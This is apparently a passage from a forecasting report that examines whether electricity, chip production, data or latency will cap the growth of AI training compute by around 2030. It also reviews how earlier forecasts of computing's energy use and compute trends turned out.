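Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to powering AI, because power costs much less than the chips. In 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts. A gas-fired power station cost about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with carbon capture. A developer who paid for the power stations as well as the chips would have spent an extra $1,500 to $4,000 per chip on construction and about $2,000 on running costs, together at most 20% of the chip's price. Epoch AI expected this share to reach 40% by 2030. Computing power per dollar was doubling every two years, but computing power per watt only every three, so each dollar spent on chips would need twice as much electricity by the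 end of the decade. Epoch AI thought that supplying more than about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort.

Most of the delay comes from the grid. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but in 2024 new plants in the US were waiting five years on average for a grid connection, and a new transmission line typically took ten. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting to connect, according to Infobae. That is about 20 times the capacity of all existing data centres, but the queue also includes power stations and storage, so it doesn't measure demand from AI. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres alone far exceed the peak demand that the local grids can support, though the IEA does not expect developers to build all of them.

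Many US developers are trying to avoid the queue by generating their own power. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that, as of August 2026, they planned about 180 GW of new gas-fired plants, close to the EU's entire gas capacity. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* puts planned capacity at 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world. If developers completed all the US plants by 2030, power would hardly limit AI there, since 180 GW is more than the IEA expects data centres to add worldwide.

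Developers almost certainly won't complete all 180 GW of the planned on-site gas plants. Between 2000 and 2010 the US added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year, and at that pace 180 GW would take seven years. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes many of the on-site projects as still in their early stages, with technical and financial hurdles ahead. An AI data centre's demand swings quickly and widely, which is hard for a small independent power plant to follow. Some developers are installing jet engines as generators, but Tom's Hardware reports that these are in short supply. Still, if developers completed a sixth of the planned plants, they would add 30 GW, as much as Epoch AI's central estimate for all AI data centres in the US.

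Data centres can also shift power from other uses to AI. Epoch AI reserved 60 GW for those other uses but noted that cloud companies might reallocate some of it if AI proved more profitable. If other uses stayed at 37 GW, growth of 15% a year would leave 56 GW for AI instead of 33 GW, and the largest run could draw 14 GW. The estimate would also depend less on the growth rate, since the result at 30% growth would be less than five times the result at 10%, instead of twelve times.

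A single training run can use more of this power if developers can train a model in several places at once. Epoch AI thought that one campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and that a run supplied by one local grid was unlikely to exceed 10 GW, about what it expected for all of Northern Virginia, which has nearly 300 data centres. The higher figures in its range, up to 45 GW, are for a run spread across the country.

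In such a run, each site processes part of a batch of training data, then exchanges model updates with the other sites. The volume of data constrains these exchanges more than distance does. Even an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would add only about a tenth of a second to each exchange. But with one 2024 network switch at each site, exchanging updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would take about five seconds. That would limit a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP, well short of 2e29. Epoch AI expected developers to use faster switches, with 8 to 32 for each pair of sites, which would raise the limit to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP. It considered the extra fibre cheap compared with the rest of the project.

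Politics could raise or lower the limit on AI's power supply. In November 2026, 14 Democrats in Congress joined Republicans in advancing a bill that would speed up fossil fuel projects and AI data centres by limiting environmental reviews, according to Common Dreams. Residents near planned sites are opposing them, partly because they blame data centres for higher electricity bills. The IEA has not yet found a clear relationship between data-centre growth and electricity prices, but a local moratorium can delay a project even if the complaint behind it is wrong. Climate policy seems to have limited the power supply less than it could have. Epoch AI had listed the carbon-neutrality pledges of Google, Microsoft and Amazon as a possible constraint on the choice of fuel, but doubted they would hold under economic pressure. The IEA now expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for US data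 centres by 2030.

Each of these changes takes time, so the ceiling is firmer for near dates than for distant ones. Epoch AI estimated that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity three to five years after deciding to. A decision at the end of 2026 would therefore add capacity between late 2029 and late 2031. Data-centre operators have also signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but nuclear plants take longer to build than gas or solar ones. The IEA also considers higher demand possible mainly after 2030, once investment has relieved some of the bottlenecks. A forecaster can treat the power supply as nearly fixed for a crossing projected in 2028, but for one in 2033 the ceiling depends largely on power stations that developers have yet to order.

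## How many chips could be made, and which limit comes first?

Epoch AI's 2024 study ranked chip production second among the limits on AI training, after power. Dylan Patel, founder of the data-centre tracking firm SemiAnalysis, reversed that order in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He expects the machines that print chips to be the main limit by 2030. Both estimates depend on how fast each stage of chip manufacturing can grow.

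### How an AI chip is made

Chipmakers build circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, in a factory called a fab. They then cut the wafer into chips and join the processors to memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than a thousand process steps. Four stages matter most for the supply of AI chips.

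A lithography machine prints each layer of a chip by shining light through a stencil. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026) puts 2025 shipments at 48. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. According to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, that means 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML's suppliers limit how fast it can increase production. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German optics company Carl Zeiss work on them.

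**Wafers.** Wafer output grows as fast as chipmakers can build and equip fabs. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers. In June 2025 the industry association SEMI (2025) forecast that world capacity at 7 nm and below would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 14% a year. Spending more makes capacity grow faster, but less than proportionally. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, increased its capital spending by 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its wafer capacity grew by 8% a year.

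**High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** is the fast memory stacked beside AI processors. In 2024, makers were increasing HBM output quickly by converting production lines for ordinary DRAM, the memory in phones and computers, and forecasts of further growth ranged from 45% to 60% a year. But a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. Memory makers also lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so Patel expects no significant new ones before late 2027. Until then, making more memory for AI largely means making less for phones and computers.

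Packaging, the last stage, joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. Patel considers packaging much simpler than making the chips. It was a bottleneck mainly because the industry had to build the capacity from almost nothing.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 one developer could put about 100 million H100-equivalents into a training run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. That would be enough for 9e29 FLOP, with a range of 1e29 to 5e30. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 20 million H100-equivalents.

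Two assumptions account for most of the twentyfold range in chips. Epoch AI assumed that production of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and after six years the faster rate gives 13 times the yearly output of the slower one. It also assumed that one developer would own 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips, a fourfold range, and would use about 80% of them for training. Combining the extremes of both assumptions would make the range more than fiftyfold. The range in FLOP is wider than that in chips because the length of the training run also varies, from two to nine months.

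Epoch AI expected output of leading-edge wafers to grow by only 5% to 20% a year, far more slowly than output of AI processors. Processor output can grow faster than wafer output for a while because AI used only a small share of those wafers. The 2 million H100s projected for 2024 needed about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. If total wafer output grew 14% a year and AI's use doubled every year from a 5% share, AI would use all of the wafers in a little over five years. If AI's use grew 60% a year instead, it would take almost nine years.

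AI processors seem to be displacing other products on wafers faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its main estimate, from 2024, gave AI processors about 20% of leading-edge wafers. The figure discussed in the Patel interview is around 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2027 for Nvidia alone. The 20% estimate therefore looks too low for the next few years, and AI chip supply will sooner reach the point where it can grow only as fast as wafer output and chip design allow. As an upper bound, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run would be 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP if TSMC devoted all its capacity at 5 nm and below to AI processors from 2024 on.

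Fabs also need skilled workers. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) concludes that worker shortages make a cumulative capacity of more than 1e36 FLOP by 2034 unlikely. That limit is very loose, because Epoch AI's highest estimate for all the world's AI chips in 2030 is 4e31 FLOP a year, and at that rate 1e36 FLOP would take 25,000 years. The finding counts against scenarios of explosive growth, but Negele and colleagues consider a significant expansion plausible.

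### From lithography machines to gigawatts

Patel estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A memory wafer needs only about five passes, but there are so many of them that memory accounts for over a third of the total.

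An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips requires 2 million passes, so producing that many chips in a year takes 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

He then counts the machines. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a yearly number that rises to 100 by 2030 gives about 700. If every one of them worked only on AI chips, they could produce

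700 / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

Patel puts current production at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. When AI would reach the lithography limit depends on the growth rate and on how many machines work for other industries. Starting from 25 gigawatts in 2026 and letting the number of machines grow along Patel's path, AI chip production would hit the limit in these years:

| Growth of AI chip production | AI gets every machine | AI gets half |
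|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2029 | 2028 |
| 1.5x a year | 2032 | 2030 |

Patel's own date of 2028 or 2029 implies growth near the faster rate. His inputs are round numbers from a conversation, and his firm sells the detailed data behind them, so outsiders can check his arithmetic more easily than his inputs.

SEMI's forecast offers a partial check. Making 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year would take over 900,000 3 nm wafers a month. That is about two thirds of all the capacity SEMI expects at 7 nm and below in 2028, so on those figures fab capacity would also be a tight limit.

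### What the calculation holds fixed

The 200-gigawatt figure depends on several choices. The next table shows how changing each one alone affects yearly output in 2030, in gigawatts and in computing power.

| Change to Patel's calculation | Gigawatts a year | Computing power (his case = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1 |
| AI gets a quarter of the EUV machines | 50 | 0.25 |
| ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 | 216 | 1.1 |
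| ASML keeps growing 30% a year until 2030 | 247 | 1.2 |
| Machines handle 100 wafers an hour, up from 75 | 267 | 1.3 |
| Chips use twice the power per square millimetre | 400 | 1.2 |
| Chips do 1.28x more per watt each year from 2026 | 200 | 2.7 |

If ASML's output grew 30% a year until 2030, it would make about 186 EUV machines that year, almost twice as many as Patel assumed. But fabs would have only about a quarter more machines in total, because they keep using old ones for a decade or more. ASML may also miss its plans. According to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, it once planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, but it shipped about half that number.

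Chipmakers can increase output immediately by upgrading their existing machines to run faster. Patel left this out for simplicity. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says that ASML's third-quarter revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines was about €400 million above its guidance, largely because customers wanted productivity upgrades.

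Chip efficiency has the largest effect on computing power but doesn't change the number of gigawatts. The last row uses the long-run trend in operations per watt and assumes that better chips need no extra lithography, which is optimistic. The row on power density shows a change that mostly affects gigawatts. Patel suggests that doubling the power per square millimetre might yield only 20% more performance, in which case the same wafers would fill twice as many gigawatts of data centres but provide only 20% more computing power. A forecaster who states a chip ceiling in gigawatts should therefore say which chips it refers to.

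**Older factories.** Fabs can make 7 nm chips without EUV, with the previous type of lithography machine. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, asked why the industry couldn't fall back on older factories. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as the much newer B100, which seems a tolerable loss if EUV machines are scarce.

Dylan Patel answered that the real loss would be much larger. Large models run on many chips at once, and data move at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and a tenth of that between racks. Spreading a model over more, weaker chips therefore slows it down. He pointed out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips. This comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because he says both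 chips come from the same process generation. The difference must come from design and networking, so a new 7 nm design could achieve some of the same speedup. He accepts that companies may use older fabs if computing power becomes valuable enough.

TSMC is already converting part of a 28 nm fab in Taiwan to 3 nm, according to *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026). Conversion saves the time of constructing a building, but the fab still needs EUV machines.

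**Ordinary memory.** Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would give three to four times as many bits per wafer, but the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. A stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of chip edge delivers 0.06 to 0.13. Slower chips might suit work that isn't urgent, but Patel doubts that many customers want slower service, since the most valuable tasks tend to be urgent.

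**Willingness to pay.** The 3.5 EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a blog post by Dwarkesh Patel and a researcher at the AI Futures Project, describes the same imbalance as a "fab CapEx overhang". TSMC invested $150 billion over five years, and Nvidia used about a fifth of its capacity. If fabs lose their value over five years, Nvidia's share of that investment comes to $6 billion a year, which supported about $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Nvidia could easily pay for new fabs itself.

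Fabs are cheap, which is a good argument against a permanent limit on chip production. It is a weaker argument against a limit in 2028, because suppliers have to believe in the demand before they expand, and many remember earlier busts. Makers of gas turbines expanded for an electricity boom in the early 2000s, and the collapse in demand almost bankrupted them. Even suppliers who are willing to expand can't quickly train people to polish EUV mirrors.

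Beliefs about how many EUV machines ASML can make can change within months. In March 2026, Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to just over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. By July, ASML was considering 110 for 2028. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that it would do this partly by testing each machine less and using research space for production. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that in October ASML was looking for ways to expand further.

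### Power or chips?

Epoch AI's central estimate for power, 8 gigawatts, would support a training run of about 2.7e29 FLOP, and its central estimate for chips would support 9e29 FLOP. Power is therefore the first limit, and the chip limit is 3.4 times higher. If training compute grows 4x a year, it would reach the chip limit less than a year after the power limit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that neither power nor chip supply is likely to stop current growth before 2030. It projects enough energy for training runs of about 10 gigawatts, and enough chips for a run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4's. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumed, 10 gigawatts would support about 3e29 FLOP, while 100,000 times GPT-4's compute is about 2e30 FLOP. On these figures too, power would become the limit first, a little over a year before chips.

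Patel argues that power is not the limit because it has many substitutes. If the large turbines sell out, developers can buy ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment alone. Developers can also afford the less efficient options, since doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 only from about $1.40 an hour to $1.50. EUV machines have no such substitutes. The easy way to get more AI chips, taking capacity from phones and computers, is also nearly exhausted, because Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

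Orders for ASML's machines support his view. Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reports that by July 2026 customers had booked nearly all of ASML's expanded EUV capacity through 2027. An analyst quoted by LaPedus estimates that TSMC will get 38 machines in 2027 and wants about 45. ASML now says its planned output for 2027 and 2028 won't fully meet demand.

A shortage of EUV machines would limit the growth of AI only if developers build data centres much faster than the IEA expects, though. In its 2026 outlook, described in the previous section, the IEA expects the world to add about 90 gigawatts of data centres for AI by the end of the decade, or some 22 gigawatts a year. By Patel's figures, a quarter of the EUV machines in use in 2030 could supply twice that. Patel thinks developers are already building much faster than the IEA expects, since he counts about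 20 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026 in the US alone.

The two sides also measure different things. Epoch AI asked how large a single training run in the US could be if utilities expanded no faster than forecast. Patel asks how many chips the whole world can make in a year if developers pay whatever power costs. A forecaster who accepts both analyses could expect power to delay the largest runs in the next few years and chips to limit total computing power after that. Patel says the bottleneck moves almost every year, from packaging to power in 2025, then to the clean rooms inside fabs in 2026 and 2027, and to EUV machines from 2028 or 2029.

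### Why the first limit comes early

Epoch AI also estimated two limits besides power and chips. The first is training data. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 30 times as many as the largest known training sets in 2024. Under the usual scaling laws, developers increase model size and data in proportion, so 30 times the data allows roughly 900 times the compute. Images, audio and video would add more data, and text written by AI models could add still more.

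The second limit is latency. Training happens in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before it. Developers can process more data per step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data teach the model little. A larger model then needs more steps in sequence, and only a limited number fit into a training run of a given length.

The table gives all four ranges for 2030 and the dates when training runs would reach them if they grew 4x a year from Grok 4.

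| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with the run spread across the US | 2e28 to 2e30 | early 2028 to mid-2031 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | spring 2029 to early 2032 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | end of 2028 to late 2034 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | late 2031 to spring 2034 |

(The dates treat the 2030 ceilings as fixed. Power and chip supplies will be lower before 2030 and higher after it, so for those two limits the true ranges are wider.)

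The ranges for power, chips and data overlap, so any of the three could come first. The trend reaches the lowest limit first, and the expected date of reaching it is earlier than the expected date for any single limit. Suppose four independent limits each have a 50% chance of stopping the trend by 2030. The chance that none of them does is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%, so there is a 94% chance that at least one does. If the date of each limit follows a normal distribution centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of two years, the median date for the first of two limits is about 2029, and for the first of four it is about 2028.

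Growth may be unlikely to continue until 2030 even if each limit, studied separately, probably allows it, because any one limit can stop growth. A forecaster who ignores this will overestimate the chance of continued growth, by an amount that depends on how independent the limits are. Heavy investment in AI would raise the supply of both power and chips, and a loss of confidence would lower both. If the limits always moved together, growth would reach them all at the same time.

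Substitution also weakens the conclusion, because the calculation assumes that one exhausted input is enough to stop growth. If developers can meet a need in several ways, they run short only when every option has run out, and the expected date for that is later than for any single option. For example, if two interchangeable sources of power are each expected to run out around 2030, with the same two-year spread, the median date for running out of both is about 2031.

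Power and chips can also partly replace each other. Developers who are short of chips can run them harder and use more electricity, while those short of power can buy more chips and run each one slower, which takes less energy per operation. The exchange is inefficient, as the 20% gain from doubling the power density shows, but it means that neither limit is absolute. The argument from several limits is strongest for inputs that nothing else can replace, so Patel's claim about EUV machines matters more than a shortage of any one kind of turbine.

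### How far away are the limits set by physics?

All the ceilings so far depend on what industry can build in a few years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publishers call a rough research note, examines what physics would allow, leaving out human obstacles such as regulation.

The note's measure of chip technology is operations per joule. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, known as Landauer's limit, which allows at most about 3e20 erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so the limit is 3e19 operations per joule. Forethought puts current chips at about 1e13, which leaves room for roughly six orders of magnitude of improvement. That starting point is debatable, because an H100 manages about 3e12 at 8-bit precision, which would leave seven. Reversible computing, which avoids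 erasing bits, might exceed the 3e19 limit.

The current way of making chips can provide only about two of those orders of magnitude, a factor of 200. At the historical improvement rate of 1.28x a year, using them up would take 21 years.

The note uses energy as the limit on chip production on Earth. AI chips consume 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today. Multiplying these two factors gives 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

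Better chips and more chips together could therefore raise the world's computing power by about 11 orders of magnitude without leaving Earth. That would take 28 years if computing power grew 2.5x a year, or 37 years if it grew 2x a year.

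## How did earlier forecasts of limits turn out?

Forecasters have been projecting computing trends towards limits for decades, and several of their dates have now passed. The best documented cases concern electricity.

### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the Internet used 8% of US electricity and that all digital equipment used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article and the dispute that followed.

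Huber and Mills got their 8% by multiplying an estimated number of devices by the electricity each one used. They assumed that a typical PC with its peripherals drew 1,000 watts. Specialists from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the US Environmental Protection Agency and an industry association replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. Because people turn their machines off or let them sleep, an office PC with its monitor and printer averaged 60 watts over the year. Huber and Mills had also counted twice as many PCs in businesses as there were.

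Jonathan Koomey of the Berkeley laboratory then redid the whole calculation. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, put all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity used to manufacture it. He found errors by factors of 4 to 25, all of which made electricity use look larger. Independent mistakes would have partly cancelled out. (Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association.)

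Koomey also checked Mills's claim against US electricity sales, which didn't require counting devices. If the Internet were adding as much demand as Mills claimed, sales should have been growing faster, but their growth had slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year afterwards. Koomey accepted that settling the matter this way would take several more years of sales data.

The wrong starting level alone would have made the forecast wrong. A share has to grow by 14% a year to rise from 13% to 50% in ten years. At that rate, a share that starts at 3% reaches only 12% after ten years and takes 21 years to reach half of the grid.

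The growth rate was wrong too. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to Trellis. The total for all digital equipment, including PCs and phones, was higher but still far below half. Back in 2002, a RAND study had called a 50% share within twenty years completely implausible, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. RAND's scenarios put office and communications equipment at under 5%.

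### A good starting level and the wrong efficiency

Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, made a more careful projection but a different error. They estimated that consumer devices, networks and data centres, including their manufacture, would use between 8% (best case) and 51% (worst case) of the world's electricity in 2030. They expected the result to fall between their best and middle cases, and doubted that the worst case would be affordable.

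For data centres, their range was 3% to 13% of world electricity. The middle case was 2,967 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 7.5%, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Their starting point was about 196 TWh in 2010, which later research put at 194. For each following year, they calculated

this year's electricity = last year's electricity × traffic growth × (1 − efficiency gain)

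The study used a forecast by the network company Cisco that traffic within and between data centres would grow 23% a year from 2013 to 2018, and extended that growth to 2030. Total data-centre traffic then grew by roughly 25% a year. The assumed efficiency gain, meaning the yearly fall in electricity per unit of traffic, was 15%, 10% or 5% in the three cases, and 5% in all of them from 2022.

The next table shows how much depends on that gain, if traffic grows 25% a year and the gain stays constant.

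| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of electricity use per year | Electricity use after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 13 times as much |
| 10% | 12.5% | 6 times |
| 15% | 6% | 2.5 times |
| 20% | 0% | unchanged |
| 25% | −6% | 0.4 times |

This is another example of a limit that moves. In the projection for mobile networks, traffic growth and efficiency both varied between cases, and the worst case for 2030 was about 80 times the best.

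Andrae and Edler calculated that data centres would have to cut electricity per unit of traffic 17-fold between 2015 and 2030, or 17% a year, to keep their total use flat. They foresaw a fourfold cut. The industry was already cutting electricity per unit of traffic by more than 17% a year. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, estimated from the stock of equipment, instead of from traffic, that the world's data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010. Andrae and Edler's middle case was already roughly 325 TWh for 2013. Data-centre traffic grew 11-fold between 2010 and 2018, according to co-author Koomey's summary, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), so electricity per unit of traffic fell by about 25% a year.

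*How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) gives three reasons for the plateau. Servers and storage drives became more efficient. Virtualisation, which lets several applications share one server, reduced the number of servers needed for each application. Companies also moved their computing to very large data centres with efficient cooling. Traffic figures don't reflect these changes, so a projection based on traffic includes the growth in demand but misses most of what offsets it.

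Andrae has since revised his predictions down, according to Data Center Dynamics, but people still quote the old ones out of context.

### The plateau ends

The researchers who had been right about efficiency also had trouble predicting how long it would keep offsetting growth in demand. In 2020, Koomey and his co-authors judged that known improvements could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of demand, if companies and governments kept pushing for them. Their measure of demand, the number of virtual machines running in data centres, had grown 6.5-fold in eight years. At that pace demand doubles every three years, so their forecast covered only the period to about 2021. Masanet and Lei warned that demand from AI could start to outpace efficiency gains later in the decade.

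The plateau in US data centre electricity use had already ended. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that US data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. It attributes the rise mainly to servers with AI processors. The same laboratory's previous report, from 2016, had projected that use would stay flat to 2020 on current trends and fall with more efficiency. Actual use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of that report's scenarios.

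Berkeley's reports on US data-centre electricity use show how hard it is to predict a change in trend, since extending the recent trend would have given the wrong answer twice. Use doubled between 2000 and 2005, and according to slides published by the Environmental Law Institute, the question then was whether it would double again by 2011. It hardly grew after 2008. By the time of the 2016 report, the question was whether use would stay flat until 2020, but it rose.

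Mills (2025) continued his case in *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, telling Congress that data centres need more power because computing has become more efficient. He said a smartphone with the computer efficiency of 1984 would use more electricity than an office building, so the billions of phones in use today could not exist. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century observation that using a fuel more efficiently can increase total consumption. The effect is real, and it is a good reason not to project demand and efficiency independently. But computers were becoming more efficient both when electricity use was flat and when it was rising, so a forecaster can't use the paradox to predict which will come next.

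For Huber and Mills's forecast to come true, digital electricity use had to grow 18% a year, assuming total US use kept growing at the 3% a year they reported. Electricity use by US data centres did grow at 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, two decades later than they expected. Even so, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, and its central projection for 2030 is only 12%.

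Andrae and Edler's best case may also come close. Multiplying its traffic by its electricity use per unit of traffic gives about 1,100 TWh for data centres in 2030, and the IEA now expects 1,000. If the IEA is right, the best case will have come close for a reason Andrae and Edler did not consider, since they based it on Internet traffic and not on AI.

### The 2018 trend in AI training compute

In May 2018, OpenAI's blog post *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Training compute rose some 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go. OpenAI saw reasons to think the trend could continue for a while.

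Others estimated how long anyone could pay for the trend to continue. Later in 2018, Ryan Carey, writing for the research project AI Impacts, estimated that it could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, to between early 2022 and 2028, depending on how much developers or governments would spend and how quickly computing became cheaper. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology extended the same trend to prove that it had to break. They found that if it continued, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP by 2026.

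The growth of training compute slowed at about the time OpenAI described the trend, years before even the early end of Carey's range. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have taken more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Calculations like these give the latest date at which a trend must end, but developers can slow down long before they run out of money. Growth did slow, but training compute still increased about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in 2025, or a little over 4x a year. Expecting growth to slow was therefore more accurate than taking the GDP calculation as a sign that growth was nearly over.

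The original error came from the choice of time window. OpenAI's trend covered about five years, starting when researchers trained leading models on a couple of graphics cards. Going from two chips to thousands was an enormous increase in compute that a field can make only once. The window also ended on an unusually large training run, which made the slope steeper.

### Has Moore's law ended?

Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, described a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Engineers and executives have predicted or announced the law's end many times since, and whether they were right depends on what one measures.

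The Forbes article happens to include a forecast that can be checked, from the US Semiconductor Industry Association:

| | Leading chip in 1999 | Forecast for about a decade later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 21 million | 1,400 million | 67 times |
| Clock speed | 400 MHz | 1,800 MHz | 4.5 times |
| Power | 90 watts | 175 watts | 1.9 times |

Chipmakers reached the forecast transistor count within the decade. They passed the forecast speed in about two years and were selling chips above 3,000 MHz by the end of 2002. Then clock speeds almost stopped rising, because faster chips produced more heat than manufacturers could remove. Someone tracking clock speed could reasonably say that progress ended in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept climbing long after.

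In 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead while defending the prices of his company's new graphics cards. He meant that chip prices were no longer falling steadily. Buyers of AI processors care more about the price of a given amount of computation, and by the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, computing power per dollar was still doubling every two years in 2024.

Energy efficiency matters most for the power ceiling. Andrae and Edler lowered their assumed efficiency gains to 5% a year from 2022 because they expected smaller gains from Moore's law. Andrae's later paper, *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, criticised other studies for assuming that Moore's law would continue forever. Yet Epoch AI's trend for operations per watt implies that the energy an AI chip needs per operation fell by about 22% a year between 2010 and 2024. This happened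 partly because transistors shrank and partly because designers built circuits specialised for the arithmetic that AI models use. A forecaster who correctly predicts that transistors will stop shrinking can therefore still be wrong about when computing will run short of power.

### What the errors have in common

Several of these forecasts treated efficiency as more predictable than it was. Andrae and Edler assumed too little improvement, while the 2016 Berkeley report assumed that efficiency gains would keep offsetting growth in demand. A forecaster who corrects for the first mistake can easily make the second. Projecting demand and efficiency separately and varying both helps, because small changes in their growth rates can switch projected energy use between rising and falling.

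Short windows harmed forecasts to a similar degree. OpenAI had five years of data, and Andrae and Edler extended a five-year traffic forecast by another twelve years. The forecasters could not tell from these windows alone that the growth was temporary.

Treating ceilings as fixed caused errors mainly in chip forecasts, where engineers knew the limits of the current method but could not foresee what would replace it. In the compute case, the ceiling was a budget, which also rose. Capital spending on AI has since reached a level that would have seemed implausible in 2018. But the trend slowed well before the budget ran out, so treating the budget as fixed had little effect on the forecast.

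These cases are too selective a sample for calculating a failure rate. Huber and Mills became famous because they were so far off, and Moore's law became famous because it lasted. Forecasts that were slightly wrong, or right for unremarkable reasons, rarely get a rebuttal or a retrospective. For electricity, Shehabi and colleagues cite broader evidence that utilities have consistently overestimated both peak and average demand. That is a reason to suspect that utilities' current forecasts are also too high, although the earlier forecasters did not have a customer whose demand had more than doubled in five years.

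## Which stretch of the data sets the growth rate?

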